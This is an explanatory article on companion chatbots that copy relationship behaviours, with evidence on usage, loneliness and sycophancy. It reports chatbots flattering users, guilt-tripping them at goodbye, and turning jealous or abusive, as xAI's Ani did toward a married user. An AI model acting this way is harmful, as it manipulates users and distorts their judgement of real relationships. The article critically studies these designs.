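# Companion chatbots that imitate human relationships: agreement, emotional mirroring, unprompted messages and silent treatment

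## Companion chatbots and the human behaviour they copy

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company offers, or a user sets up, as a friend, partner or confidant, and that people use mainly for the relationship. Replika, which launched in 2017, is an early example. Others include Character.AI, Chai and Talkie. Users type or speak, and the chatbot replies in the voice of a particular person, such as a girlfriend, an old friend or a character from a novel. It also copies how people behave in close relationships. It may take the user's side in a quarrel, mention a detail from last week, or send a message unprompted after a day without contact. Some companion chatbots plead with the user to stay, and some stop answering after an argument.

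### Dedicated apps and assistants turned into companions

Companion chatbots differ from assistants more in purpose than in technology. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, read the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including four companions and four assistants. Both groups used similar components to remember users and contact them, but the developers used those components for different purposes. The companion projects presented the ongoing relationship as the reason to use the chatbot.

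Dedicated companion apps advertise that purpose. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined six popular ones in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Replika's description was "The AI companion who cares", Chai's was "Social AI platform", and Talkie invited people to create an "AI-Powered Universe". Replika centres on a single companion, while Chai, Talkie and Character.AI offer a range of characters, and users create the ones on Character.AI. The companies earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, on some apps, advertising, so they gain when people stay longer.

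Other people start from a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, then give it a name, a character and a file of shared history. Feng and Xiao's team interviewed ten women who had done this. Nine described the result as a romantic partner, and six had no prior programming experience. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of about 18 and 25. Six named general assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok) as the platform, and the rest named dedicated apps.

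Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30. Some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT, so a product's label is a poor guide to whether a given user uses it as a companion.

### How many people use them

Surveys give very different numbers because they measure different things. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*, a report by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% said they use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. About half of US adults never use a chatbot, so the 4% is roughly one in twelve chatbot users. In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found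 that 3% of adults, and 7% of those under 30, use Character.AI, compared with 44% of adults who use ChatGPT.

Some figures are much higher. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of internet-using US adults as "AI companion users". The group covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, which is about 5% of internet-using adults and close to Pew's number.

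Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used AI companions, under a definition broad enough to include ChatGPT. For adults, the Pew figure of 4% is the safest one, though people may hesitate to tell a pollster about an AI partner.

*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports that the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025.

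### The behaviours and their names

The table sets six things people do in relationships beside the form each takes in a chatbot.

| Human behaviour | Chatbot form | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Sycophancy: agreeing with, flattering or validating users even when this conflicts with the truth or their interests | A user describes trouble with her boyfriend, and the companion tells her that she is right and he is wrong | Chen and Hiniker |
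| Echoing feelings | Emotional mirroring: replying in the emotional tone the user has just shown | A user complains that his family does not understand his autism; the reply opens "Ugh, I know" and describes a family just like it | Chen and Hiniker |
| Texting first | Proactive message: a message the chatbot sends without a user message to answer | After a long silence, the companion app Miru sends a light greeting | Feng and colleagues |
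| Pleading at goodbye | Manipulative farewell: a reply to a goodbye that uses guilt, curiosity or pressure to delay the exit | "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave" | De Freitas and colleagues |
| Silent treatment | Withholding replies, usually to show displeasure, while the relationship continues | After a quarrel the companion blocks the user, who has to win him back | Chen and Hiniker |
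| Ghosting | Ending contact without explanation | A companion that wrote every morning stops for good, and messages to it get no answer | Invented for illustration |

The term "withdrawal" covers the behaviours in the last two rows, as well as blocking and sudden coldness. Proactive messages can depend on a heartbeat, a timer that runs the model while the user is away so that it can act or write.

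### How a reply comes about

Current companion chatbots usually run on a large language model, a program that continues text. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads.

A language model needs more than grammar to predict text well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent what Linda and David each want and believe. Marks et al. argue that after learning from enough text like this, the model can simulate a vast number of real and fictional characters.

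Post-training narrows the range of characters a model plays. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods. Developers train the model to imitate curated conversations. They also collect people's judgements of its replies, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use the predicted scores to train the first model to give replies that people like. People tend to like agreement, so this method is one source of sycophancy. In ChatGPT or Claude, post-training produces a helpful assistant character.

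A companion chatbot needs a different character, called its persona, which written instructions, training or both can establish. The software gives the model any written instructions before the conversation begins, and the user often never sees them. They describe the character's name, manner, life story and relationship to the user.

A companion's memory consists of notes that the app saves and later feeds back to the language model, which by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers differ in what they let into those notes. In the code that Feng and colleagues read, the assistant GAIA treats only the user's own statements as evidence about the user. Miru, the companion in the table, also stores impressions that the model has formed, which may be mistaken and which the user never confirmed. A remark such as "I know how you get before exams" can rest on either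 kind of note, and the user can't tell which from the conversation.

When a user sends a message, the app combines the persona instructions, some of the saved notes, the recent conversation and the new message into one text. The model continues this text by generating the companion's next line one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token from the likely continuations.

### Where jealousy and sulking come from

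One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 21-year-old Character.AI user, mentioned her real-life boyfriend to her companion. It replied, "Oh, why do you have another man?" She started calling him her "boy best friend", and the companion responded slightly better.

Somebody may have written jealousy into that character, but it could also have come from the model's training text. Stories and forum posts are full of lovers who react badly to news of a rival, so when a chatbot plays a boyfriend and a rival comes up in the conversation, a jealous reply is likely. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points to this source and also raises the possibility that a company that tunes its model to keep users engaged could unintentionally reward possessive replies because they hold attention.

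There is decent evidence that models pick up emotional behaviour in this unplanned way. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, note that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced expressions of panic while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning got worse when it did. It is hard to see why a developer would train for that. But Anthropic does train its model Claude to respond warmly, as the company's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, acknowledges.

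Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had one version of Claude write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's internal activity on those stories, then artificially strengthened individual patterns while the model chose between pairs of activities. Strengthening "blissful" during the mention of an activity raised that activity by an average of 212 points on a chess-style rating of the model's preferences, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. So these patterns help determine what the model writes. They call the effect "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply that the model feels anything.

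Two other experiments offer evidence about where such patterns come from. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect emotional content in models' internal activity as accurately after pre-training alone as in the finished versions. Post-training rearranged emotional content that was already there. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers gave models extra training on stories about human characters, and the characters' traits appeared in the assistant's behaviour, although the stories gave no direct evidence of what the assistant is like.

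This evidence is indirect for companion chatbots, because the experiments tested general models and none traced a jealous message on a companion app to its cause. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is, but it does make it unsurprising that a companion chatbot would sulk without anyone having scripted it.

Sometimes, though, a developer writes the jealousy into a chatbot's instructions. Elon Musk's company xAI sells subscribers to its Grok chatbot an animated companion called Ani, whose instructions describe her as "codependent", according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. A copy that circulated online, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, includes the line "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS", though it is a repost and its wording may not be exact. A user could receive much the same possessive message from Ani and from a home-made companion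 on ChatGPT, even though quite different people were responsible for each.

Unlike jealousy, real silence from a companion app requires a mechanism that somebody built, or a fault. A language model produces some text every time the software runs it. Its training text can lead it to write a curt, sulky reply or describe a character turning away and refusing to speak, but the user still gets a message. For a reply to be missing, the surrounding software has to block the exchange or treat some output as an instruction to send nothing. Feng and colleagues found such a switch in dylan-heartbeat, an add-on that prompts a companion after a period of quiet. Whatever the model writes goes to the user's phone unless it produces a special marker meaning "no action".

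### Why people respond as they would to a person

These behaviours matter because users often respond to chatbots as they would to people, a tendency older than language models. Reeves and Nass (1996) tested whether people are polite to computers. People are usually kinder about a book when its author asks their opinion than when a stranger does, and the experiment reproduced that situation with machines. Participants worked with a computer and then rated how well it had done, answering the same questions on that computer, on a different computer or on paper. They gave more positive ratings when they answered on the computer they were judging.

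Nass also ran an experiment in which computers praised some users and criticised others. Those who were praised liked the computer better and rated it more helpful. Researchers use the phrase "computers are social actors" for the general idea that people apply to machines the rules and expectations they use with each other. The computers in the politeness study were nothing like modern chatbots, so the study cannot show how strong this response is today, but it does show that very slight cues can trigger it.

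Today's companion chatbots give much stronger social cues, and some people visibly keep up courtesies with them, such as saying goodbye when they could just close the window. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chatbot conversations for 60 ways of saying goodbye, including "ttyl". They found one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two sets. In very long conversations, the share was over half.

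Even people who know how a companion was programmed can be moved by what it does. One woman in Feng and colleagues' interviews had set up the timer that woke her companion. Once, after waking, it looked up the website of a school she had once regretted not attending, which she had mentioned only in passing, and she was moved. Asked whether the programming changed her feelings, she said that waking him was programmed but "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". This is one person's account, and everyone in her group had chosen to build a partner for themselves. Still, if someone who set the schedule can feel this way, a disclaimer at the top of the screen seems unlikely to stop others from feeling it.

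### Three views of what to copy

People disagree over how closely companion chatbots should copy human behaviour. Some want a companion to have moods and limits like a person's. One of Feng and colleagues' interviewees called an independent personality the core of an AI partner, "even though that personality may be simulated". Others want it to be steadily warm, and value qualities no human can keep up, such as the constant availability and endless tolerance that Manoli and colleagues' participants found in chatbots. Critics, including Chen and Hiniker, see deceptive patterns (also called dark patterns) in many current companions. These are designs that steer users towards the company's interest and against their own.

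Hardly anyone in this debate wants a companion with no human traits. Chen and Hiniker themselves recommend that companions copy healthy couples, who give each other space and can accept a break-up gracefully. The three camps disagree about which parts of human relationships a product should imitate. If a companion goes quiet after an insult, for example, someone in the first camp may see self-respect. Someone who wanted patience will think the companion is broken, and a critic will ask what the user has to do, or pay, to get it talking again.

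## The case for companions with moods, needs and limits of their own

Some designers and users think a companion chatbot should be able to object, ask for things and leave. They find it hard to believe in a friend who can do none of these, and they expect a companion that sometimes resists the user to flatter less.

### The argument from friction

If a chatbot praises every idea, however warmly, the user can't learn from its praise whether an idea is good. Suppose a human friend praises nine in ten of someone's good ideas and two in ten of the bad ones. The friend's praise raises the odds that an idea is good by a factor of 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2), while the chatbot's praise leaves the odds unchanged. Similarly, if a companion can't lose interest or leave, the user can't take its staying as a sign of affection.

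People grow close partly by looking after each other, and a user can't look after a companion that needs nothing. A character who has had a bad day, or who can't stand the user's favourite film, is also easier to imagine as a person. Defenders of such companions can add that someone who spends every evening with a chatbot that always agrees may lose patience with people who don't. This prediction is plausible but would need its own evidence.

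Even general assistants sometimes flatter their users. Anthropic's study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison on his weblog in May 2026, used an automatic classifier and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. If a companion chatbot behaves similarly, a user who complains about a boyfriend or a sister has a fair chance of hearing agreement that the facts don't support.

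### Friend

Friend, a startup founded by Avi Schiffmann, has tried several versions of a companion with a temper, but its original plan was the opposite. MacRumors' *New 'Friend' Necklace Offers AI Companionship* (2024) describes a $99 necklace whose companion would support and validate the wearer and encourage their ideas.

The Verge (2024) reported that by December 2024 the company's website, Friend.com, offered automatically generated characters who confided in visitors. Best of AI's *Companion Chatbot App Makes Its AI's Personalities Horrible* (2024), a summary of an article on the news site Futurism, mentions their fictional relationship troubles and substance problems. The characters could also reply harshly and block the user.

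Schiffmann argued that people find dramatic, troubled characters more engaging than friendly ones, and that users respect a chatbot more when it can block them. He may well be right about engagement, since an opening crisis gives a stranger more to respond to than "How can I help?" But engagement measures how much people talk, and they may talk a great deal to a character who upsets them. Only his word supports the claim about respect. The site reportedly had 10,000 users at the time, but that number can't show that the moods attracted them without a cheerful version of the site for comparison.

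The necklace reached buyers in 2025 at $129. It listened constantly and replied by text on the wearer's phone. Roytburg (2025), in *People destroyed the 'friend.com' AI necklace ads with graffiti*, put sales at about 3,000, with 1,000 shipped and revenue of roughly $348,000. Schiffmann claimed that the median user sent 238 messages a day, or about one every four minutes over a 16-hour day. This would be easier to believe if the count included speech the pendant overheard. Even if the figure is accurate, it describes a small group of early buyers.

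Long conversations weren't obviously making money for Schiffmann at that point. He told Roytburg that people who used the product cost him an "unfathomable" amount. So the usual suspicion, that a company adds drama to profit from longer chats, doesn't fit the 2025 pendant well. He may simply have liked the character, whose personality he had modelled on himself.

Reviewers mostly disliked the Friend pendant. Two Wired reporters titled their article "I Hate My Friend", according to Futurism, and Schiffmann conceded to Roytburg that he had "lobotomized" the AI after complaints. "Not everyone wants to be my friend," he said. He had told a reporter for Fortune (2025) that people going through a breakup would pay anything for a friend who had been there. A year later, she wore the pendant through a breakup and tearfully asked it for advice, but it had caught only "fragments" and asked her to explain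 what had happened. Tom's Guide's *I wore Friend, the AI companion that listens all day* was more favorable. Well-timed check-ins made the reviewer feel more noticed, though the pendant was sometimes snarky or misread the moment entirely.

These accounts come from a few journalists, not a sample of users, and several of the complaints concern faulty technology. Still, they don't come from the company, and none suggests that the bad temper did the wearer any good. Friend didn't advertise bad temper either. Its New York subway posters carried lines such as "I'll never bail on dinner plans", which promise the kind of perfect reliability that, according to the argument from friction, is unbelievable.

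After the poster campaign, the company went back to a website where people could start chatting for free. Schiffmann claimed that this had brought in 200,000 users. Gizmodo described an exchange on X in which someone objected that they had only typed "Hi", and Schiffmann answered that they had created a friend and made a memory. His total therefore seems to count anyone who opened a chat, and it doesn't show how many came back.

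In July 2026 the pendant returned as Friend 2.0, which has a speaker and costs $249. Each one has a randomised personality and voice that the buyer can't change, according to Engadget's *That AI wearable you don't like just got worse* (2026). *Friend Is Back With a New AI Pendant* (Wright, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and other developers, which have been giving customers more choice of voice and personality. Friend also pledges not to release updates intended to erase a companion's identity.

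This is a more attractive version of the idea than the 2024 website. A character that its owner can't rewrite has some independence, even if it never insults anyone. In the launch video the companion is gentle, and reassures a young woman who is confused by her thoughts about another woman. But the firmest limit in the product is a billing rule. Popa (2026) reports in *Friend’s AI pendant returns with a speaker, at double the price* that the companion's memories of its owner last 30 days unless the owner pays $9.99 a month.

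### AngryGF

AngryGF simulates an angry girlfriend or wife so that users can practise calming her down. In Dazed's *Could angry AI girlfriends teach men basic empathy?*, its co-founder, Emilia Aviles, says it should help people handle conflicts with their partners. In one scenario, the user has lost half his savings in the stock market. According to Geo News, each scenario has a "forgiveness level", and the user wins by raising it to 100 and loses if it falls to 0. When a writer for The Independent offered a meagre apology for ogling another woman, the simulated girlfriend replied that saying sorry wasn't enough to fix everything.

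AngryGF's hostility is easier to defend because the app is closer to a training exercise than to a companion. The user has asked for an argument and knows what it is about. It is also sensible to rehearse a hard conversation before having it with a real person.

The trouble is that someone who plays the game to raise a score may learn to flatter the chatbot, saying whatever ends its anger fastest, whether or not he means it or has understood the complaint. According to its own description on Product Hunt, *AngryGF* teaches "soothing techniques". The description also includes the claims that women are often more emotional and that direct explanations often don't help.

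A practice partner also has to respond differently to good and bad attempts, and AngryGF probably doesn't do so reliably. According to IBTimes UK, a Wired reporter sent what she thought were kind messages, such as a question about the AI's day, and got sarcastic insults back. When she suggested dinner, it sarcastically demanded "somewhere nice". Users can't learn much from anger or praise that they get whatever they say.

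### Ani

xAI released Ani, Grok's animated girlfriend, in July 2025, and there is good support for the substance of the reposted instructions that make her jealous. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's own website was exposing the instructions for several characters, Ani among them. MediaPost quoted some of the same language. People who used Ani or tested Grok's companions have also described the behaviour.

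*Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, by the New York Times reporter Kate Conger, describes a married user identified only as Carlos. He had been chatting with Ani, xAI's companion chatbot, four or five times a day and came to regret the sexual conversations. He told Ani that he was married and wanted no more intimacy. "She just went berserk on me," he said, recalling swearing and jealousy. He later deleted his chat history. xAI did not respond to Conger's request for comment about the chatbots and their safeguards.

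Carlos describes only his own conversations, but Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) gives broader support. Its testers used Grok between November 2025 and January 2026 with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, and found that the companions were possessive and compared themselves with users' real friends.

The reposted copy of *xAI Ani System Prompt* contains something like a limit. If a user is rude, Ani should turn "cold and distant" and use phrases such as "Wow, harsh" and "That's enough", though further down the same text tells her to shout expletives at rude users instead. But the prompt mostly gives her demands. She expects the user's undivided adoration and is possessive of him. In Carlos's account, the user had a limit and the companion wouldn't accept it. A participant in Chen and Hiniker's interviews had the same experience on another platform, when her companion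 told her not to wear a dress to a party.

The general argument for moods doesn't rule out Ani, even if its defenders can fairly say that nobody sensible wants her. Jealousy is a very human mood and makes a character vivid. It doesn't remedy flattery either, because a jealous girlfriend shows the user how much he matters to her. Ani's instructions describe her as "CRAZY IN LOVE" with him before he has done anything to earn it.

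### What users mean by "scripted"

Some of the better evidence for this view comes from users' complaints. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) sorted reports of problems with AI companions into categories. The second largest category, language processing and inappropriate behaviour, had 2,868 records. "Scripted" was the third most frequent term in the whole dataset, with 1,378 mentions, and the phrase "scripted response" appeared 263 times.

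Complaints in this category had a low average sentiment (+0.074), though it was higher than for functional errors. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* interprets the gap as disappointment that the companion doesn't feel real. That may be right, but an average sentiment score can't distinguish a disappointed user from a mildly annoyed one. The counts are also of mentions rather than people, so one frustrated person could contribute several.

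What the word refers to matters more. Other users in the same category complained of delayed reactions and of companions that couldn't tell main clauses from subordinate ones, which made conversation stilted. A more fluent model could fix much of that without having moods. A bad mood can also be scripted. Ani's "Wow, harsh" comes from a list of stock phrases, and the Wired reporter's attempts at kindness set off sarcasm as predictably as a cheerful bot gives compliments. The complaints are good evidence that people want replies made for them and for the moment, but weak evidence that they want a companion that sulks.

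### Whether friction needs hostility

The remedy for flattery is a reply that depends on whether the user is right. According to the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic used a classifier to check for willingness to push back, hold a position when challenged, praise ideas in proportion to their merit and speak frankly. A companion can do all of this kindly, for example by telling a user that her sister had a point without insulting the user.

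Hostility doesn't make a reply more informative and may make it less so. If a character is rude about everything, users learn to ignore the rudeness and may dismiss sound criticism too. A companion can also be both hostile and sycophantic. For example, Ani could swear at a user for mentioning his wife and still praise every business plan he showed her. Designers who want less flattery therefore have to work on honesty directly rather than give the companion a worse temper.

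Moods may still make a companion more believable. One that always disagrees in the same even tone can sound like a counsellor, and some people prefer a character who gets bored or irritable. That seems a reasonable taste for an adult who knows what she has chosen, much like preferring novels with difficult heroes. It is a reason to offer such characters, but it doesn't show that they are good for the people who talk to them.

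### Respect for something with nothing to protect

Schiffmann's point about blocking is harder to settle. When a woman tells a friend to stop shouting at her, the limit protects her, and the friend may lower his voice for her sake. As far as anyone knows, a chatbot that blocks a user for swearing has nothing comparable at stake. What Schiffmann calls respect could be no more than the user behaving to get access back, the way a driver slows down near a speed camera to avoid a fine.

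However, people do learn from practising on things that can't suffer. Children rehearse kindness with dolls, and medical students practise giving bad news to actors who aren't ill. A chatbot's simulated limits might similarly teach users to notice when another person has had enough. Users would learn little from a character that blocks them because drama is engaging. The limits would have to resemble the ones people set, with a cause the user can recognise and some way to put things right.

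Friend's pledge suggests another answer, that companions might have interests of their own to protect. The company says it respects the "grand unknowingness" of how its digital friends feel and think. If a companion did have interests, its limits would be more than a performance, and users would owe it some consideration. But Friend's treatment of its companions would then be very odd, because it assigns them personalities at random and wipes their memories of their owners if the owners stop paying.

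As of December 2026, there appears to be no controlled study showing that difficult personas benefit users, for example by making them kinder or less lonely, or by helping men who win at AngryGF handle arguments better at home. A fair test would need to include a companion that disagrees politely, since otherwise any benefit might come from the disagreement rather than the bad temper.

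## The case for constant warmth and agreement

Other designers and users want a companion that is never in a bad mood. It answers at three in the morning, stays patient when it hears the same worry for the tenth time, and takes the user's side. Few human friends could keep this up, and defenders of the design see that as a reason to build it. They argue that many people have nobody else to confide in, that validation is part of any good support, and that adults should be free to choose a relationship without conflict.

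### People with nobody else to tell

Many people have no one to confide in. YouGov's *Friendship and Loneliness* (2026), a survey of 1,066 adult US citizens, found that 17% had no close friends and 21% felt lonely always or often. Only 5% said they would ideally have no close friends, so at least 12% had none but wanted some. Among people with family incomes under $50,000, 24% had no close friends, compared with 11% of those above $100,000. Loneliness affects about one in six people worldwide, according to WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025).

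Most of these people don't use a companion chatbot, and the figures can't show that one would help them. But for someone who would otherwise tell nobody, an over-friendly chatbot should be compared with keeping quiet, not with talking to a wise and honest friend.

People who have friends and family may still not want to tell them everything. "I can cry to it instead of bothering my husband," one person told the Imagining the Digital Future Center. Another confided in AI about past wrongs because people might be judgmental. The Center defines companion users broadly, and 39% of them had told AI things they wouldn't tell other people, while 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when stressed or upset. Interviewees in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* also said they were relieved not to worry about judgment or emotional burden.

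Empathy can be judged by what it does for the person who receives it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) sets out this view, which is the best answer to the obvious objection that a chatbot's sympathy is fake. By this standard, it matters whether the user feels comforted, and a chatbot has the advantage that it doesn't get tired of comforting people.

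In the first experiment, 152 people imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father just after he had died. For each situation, they chose a reply from one of two decks, accurately labeled "HUMAN" and "AI". Across four studies, participants chose human replies more often but rated AI replies higher. They rated only the replies they had chosen, so the AI's scores may come disproportionately from people who like AI replies. Still, the results are evidence against the view that a reply stops being comforting when people know an AI wrote it.

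### What the loneliness experiments found

De Freitas and colleagues had earlier tested whether companions relieve loneliness (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, 2025). In one experiment, chatting with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help them. In a longer experiment, talking to a companion based on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day reduced loneliness among 314 people over a week.

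De Freitas and his co-authors favour "feeling heard" as the explanation, meaning the sense that someone has paid attention and understood. How well the chatbot performed in conversation also mattered, but less. Other work makes this plausible. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt more heard by AI replies than by human ones, but less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When the replies were labelled accurately, people felt equally heard by AI and human replies.

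A week is too short to show whether the relief lasts once the novelty wears off, or whether people who use a companion for a year see less of their friends. De Freitas qualified the claim in Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, saying that short daily chats reduce loneliness "at least temporarily". Attendance was also suspiciously high, with 2,198 conversations in the data, exactly seven per participant. Either nobody missed a day or the dataset leaves out the people who did. People who disliked the chatbot would be the most likely to drop out.

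Longer trials have been less encouraging. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the two groups. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the third week.

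In another trial, 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly paired fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

These results conflict with the one-week study less than they seem to. Guingrich and Graziano's loneliness scale included statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone", and a pleasant chat can cheer someone up for an evening without making that any less true. Their trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. And the students who did best had a real person at the other end of the phone who might become a friend, whereas a housebound widower of 80 may have no such person. The most likely reading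 is that companions give real but short-lived relief, and that human contact is preferable where people can get it.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of approval, because they were with people, videos, word games and journals. A companion that listened attentively and sometimes disagreed might have done just as well, particularly if feeling heard is what helps.

### Choosing a relationship without conflict

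People already choose uncritical company, such as a dog or a relative who always takes their side. Someone who argues all day at work may not want to argue in the evening too, and it would be patronising to insist that disagreement is good for them. A chatbot's constant warmth may also increase its developer's revenue, but that alone doesn't make the comfort worthless to the user.

There is good evidence that many people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, even after trying alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 US adults discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of the same model. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the third expected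 by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, so they don't seem to have confused agreement with good advice.

That preference deserves some respect, but people can only weigh harms they know about. Three exchanges with each version are too few for them to notice slow effects. The same researchers found lower satisfaction with real-life socialising after three weeks of the agreeable version, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) associates sustained use with lower well-being.

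It is also unclear what people liked about the agreeable version. Ibrahim's team made the neutral version by having the model remove any validating or affirming language in a second pass, so the neutral version lacked sympathy as well as agreement. In a separate experiment, 391 participants rated the agreeable version higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for esteem (by 0.73), but ratings for practical advice did not differ significantly. Some of that advantage may come from ordinary kindness, which a chatbot could offer without agreeing with the user.

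More approval isn't always more welcome. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies to conflicts, ranging from critical to gushing. People trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies most, and trust fell when the AI strongly took the user's side. Perceived warmth usually peaked at mild support, though in quarrels about relationships it rose again for the most flattering replies. In Ibrahim's experiments, every version had the same instructions on tone, so people got agreement without the gushing, which may be why they liked it.

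### Feelings, beliefs and actions

"Validation" covers several things, and the argument for constant warmth is much stronger for some than for others. Suppose Nadia's friend Jo cancels an hour before Nadia's birthday dinner. Nadia tells her companion chatbot that she is furious, that Jo has never cared about her, and that she is going to drop Jo from their group's planned holiday.

The chatbot could reply, "It's horrible to be let down on your birthday." This acknowledges Nadia's feeling without requiring the chatbot to know anything about Jo, since Nadia is the best authority on whether she is hurt.

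The chatbot could go further and add, "She has obviously never cared about you." It would then be endorsing a claim about Jo's feelings based only on one angry person's account. Jo may have been a bad friend for years, or she may have been ill.

Or the chatbot could tell Nadia that she is right to drop Jo from the holiday, which endorses an action. Dropping Jo might be a mistake even if Jo doesn't care about Nadia, because it could split the group and Nadia might regret it by Friday. Much of the harm would also fall on Jo, who isn't in the conversation.

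Psychotherapists who recommend validation mainly mean replies like the one about the birthday. *The who and what of validation* (Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes validation as communicating that a person's responses make sense in their situation, even if the person is wrong about the facts. In one study it reviews, people who received validating replies after describing pain reported less worry than people who received invalidating ones. Another study found no difference between validating and neutral feedback, but invalidating feedback raised people's heart rates. The evidence that dismissing feelings does harm is stronger than the evidence that validating them soothes, but both favour a companion that never tells Nadia she is being silly.

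Anger may be an exception. Kuo and her co-authors suspected that validating anger could intensify it, because angry people already feel certain and ready to act. If so, a sympathetic reply to Nadia could make her angrier. The researchers had 126 students listen to upsetting scripts about rejection, then told each student that either 90% or 10% of others had felt the same. Only eight students in the 90% group, whose feelings were validated, named anger or disgust as their strongest emotion, far too few to settle the question.

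*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence against the objection that these distinctions are too fine for real conversation and that a friend who sympathises but won't take sides will seem cold. In the study, GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other models scored each reply on how far it soothed the poster, offered another way of seeing things, or endorsed the poster's view of events and of who was to blame.

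Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.04. The chatbot's replies were more soothing than the default in both the friend role (by 0.35 standard deviations) and the therapist role (by 0.48). But the friend endorsed more than the default (by 0.21), while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10). When 94 members of the public rated a sample, they found the two about equally helpful, at 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a scale from 0 to 4. The chatbot could therefore agree less while offering just as much comfort. However, the raters were judging first replies to other people's problems, and a user who wanted an ally might feel differently by the tenth message.

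This result is a problem for companion apps, because the instruction that increased endorsement was simply to be a close friend. Users may not notice the endorsements. The public raters caught only 60% of those that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Some endorsements contain no praise or open agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, separately scores emotional validation, moral endorsement and acceptance of the user's framing. In its example of accepted framing, a person asks how to become more fearless after a car nearly hits them. A reply that only gives tips accepts that the fear was a problem, when it may have been sensible.

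Endorsing a user's actions has the weakest support. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. On seven-point scales, those who got affirmation rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the replies as better. The study measured intentions, not later behaviour, but if Nadia never apologises, both she and Jo are worse off.

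Users sometimes need agreement. If a woman writes that her partner hit her, a companion should tell her plainly that he was wrong, and only acknowledging her distress would fail her. But that answer is right because of what he did. A companion that approved of everything would give her the same answer, but it would also approve of her partner if he described his side to it.

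## The case that companion designs exploit the wish to care for others

Critics worry more about companions that ask something of the user than about those that only listen and comfort. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues quote a user whose companion would suddenly say "Don't abandon me" or "Please don't forget me" in the middle of a cheerful chat. The user sometimes comforted the companion, and at other times pressed "regenerate" to get a different reply, then felt bad about ignoring her.

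### The argument and its moral step

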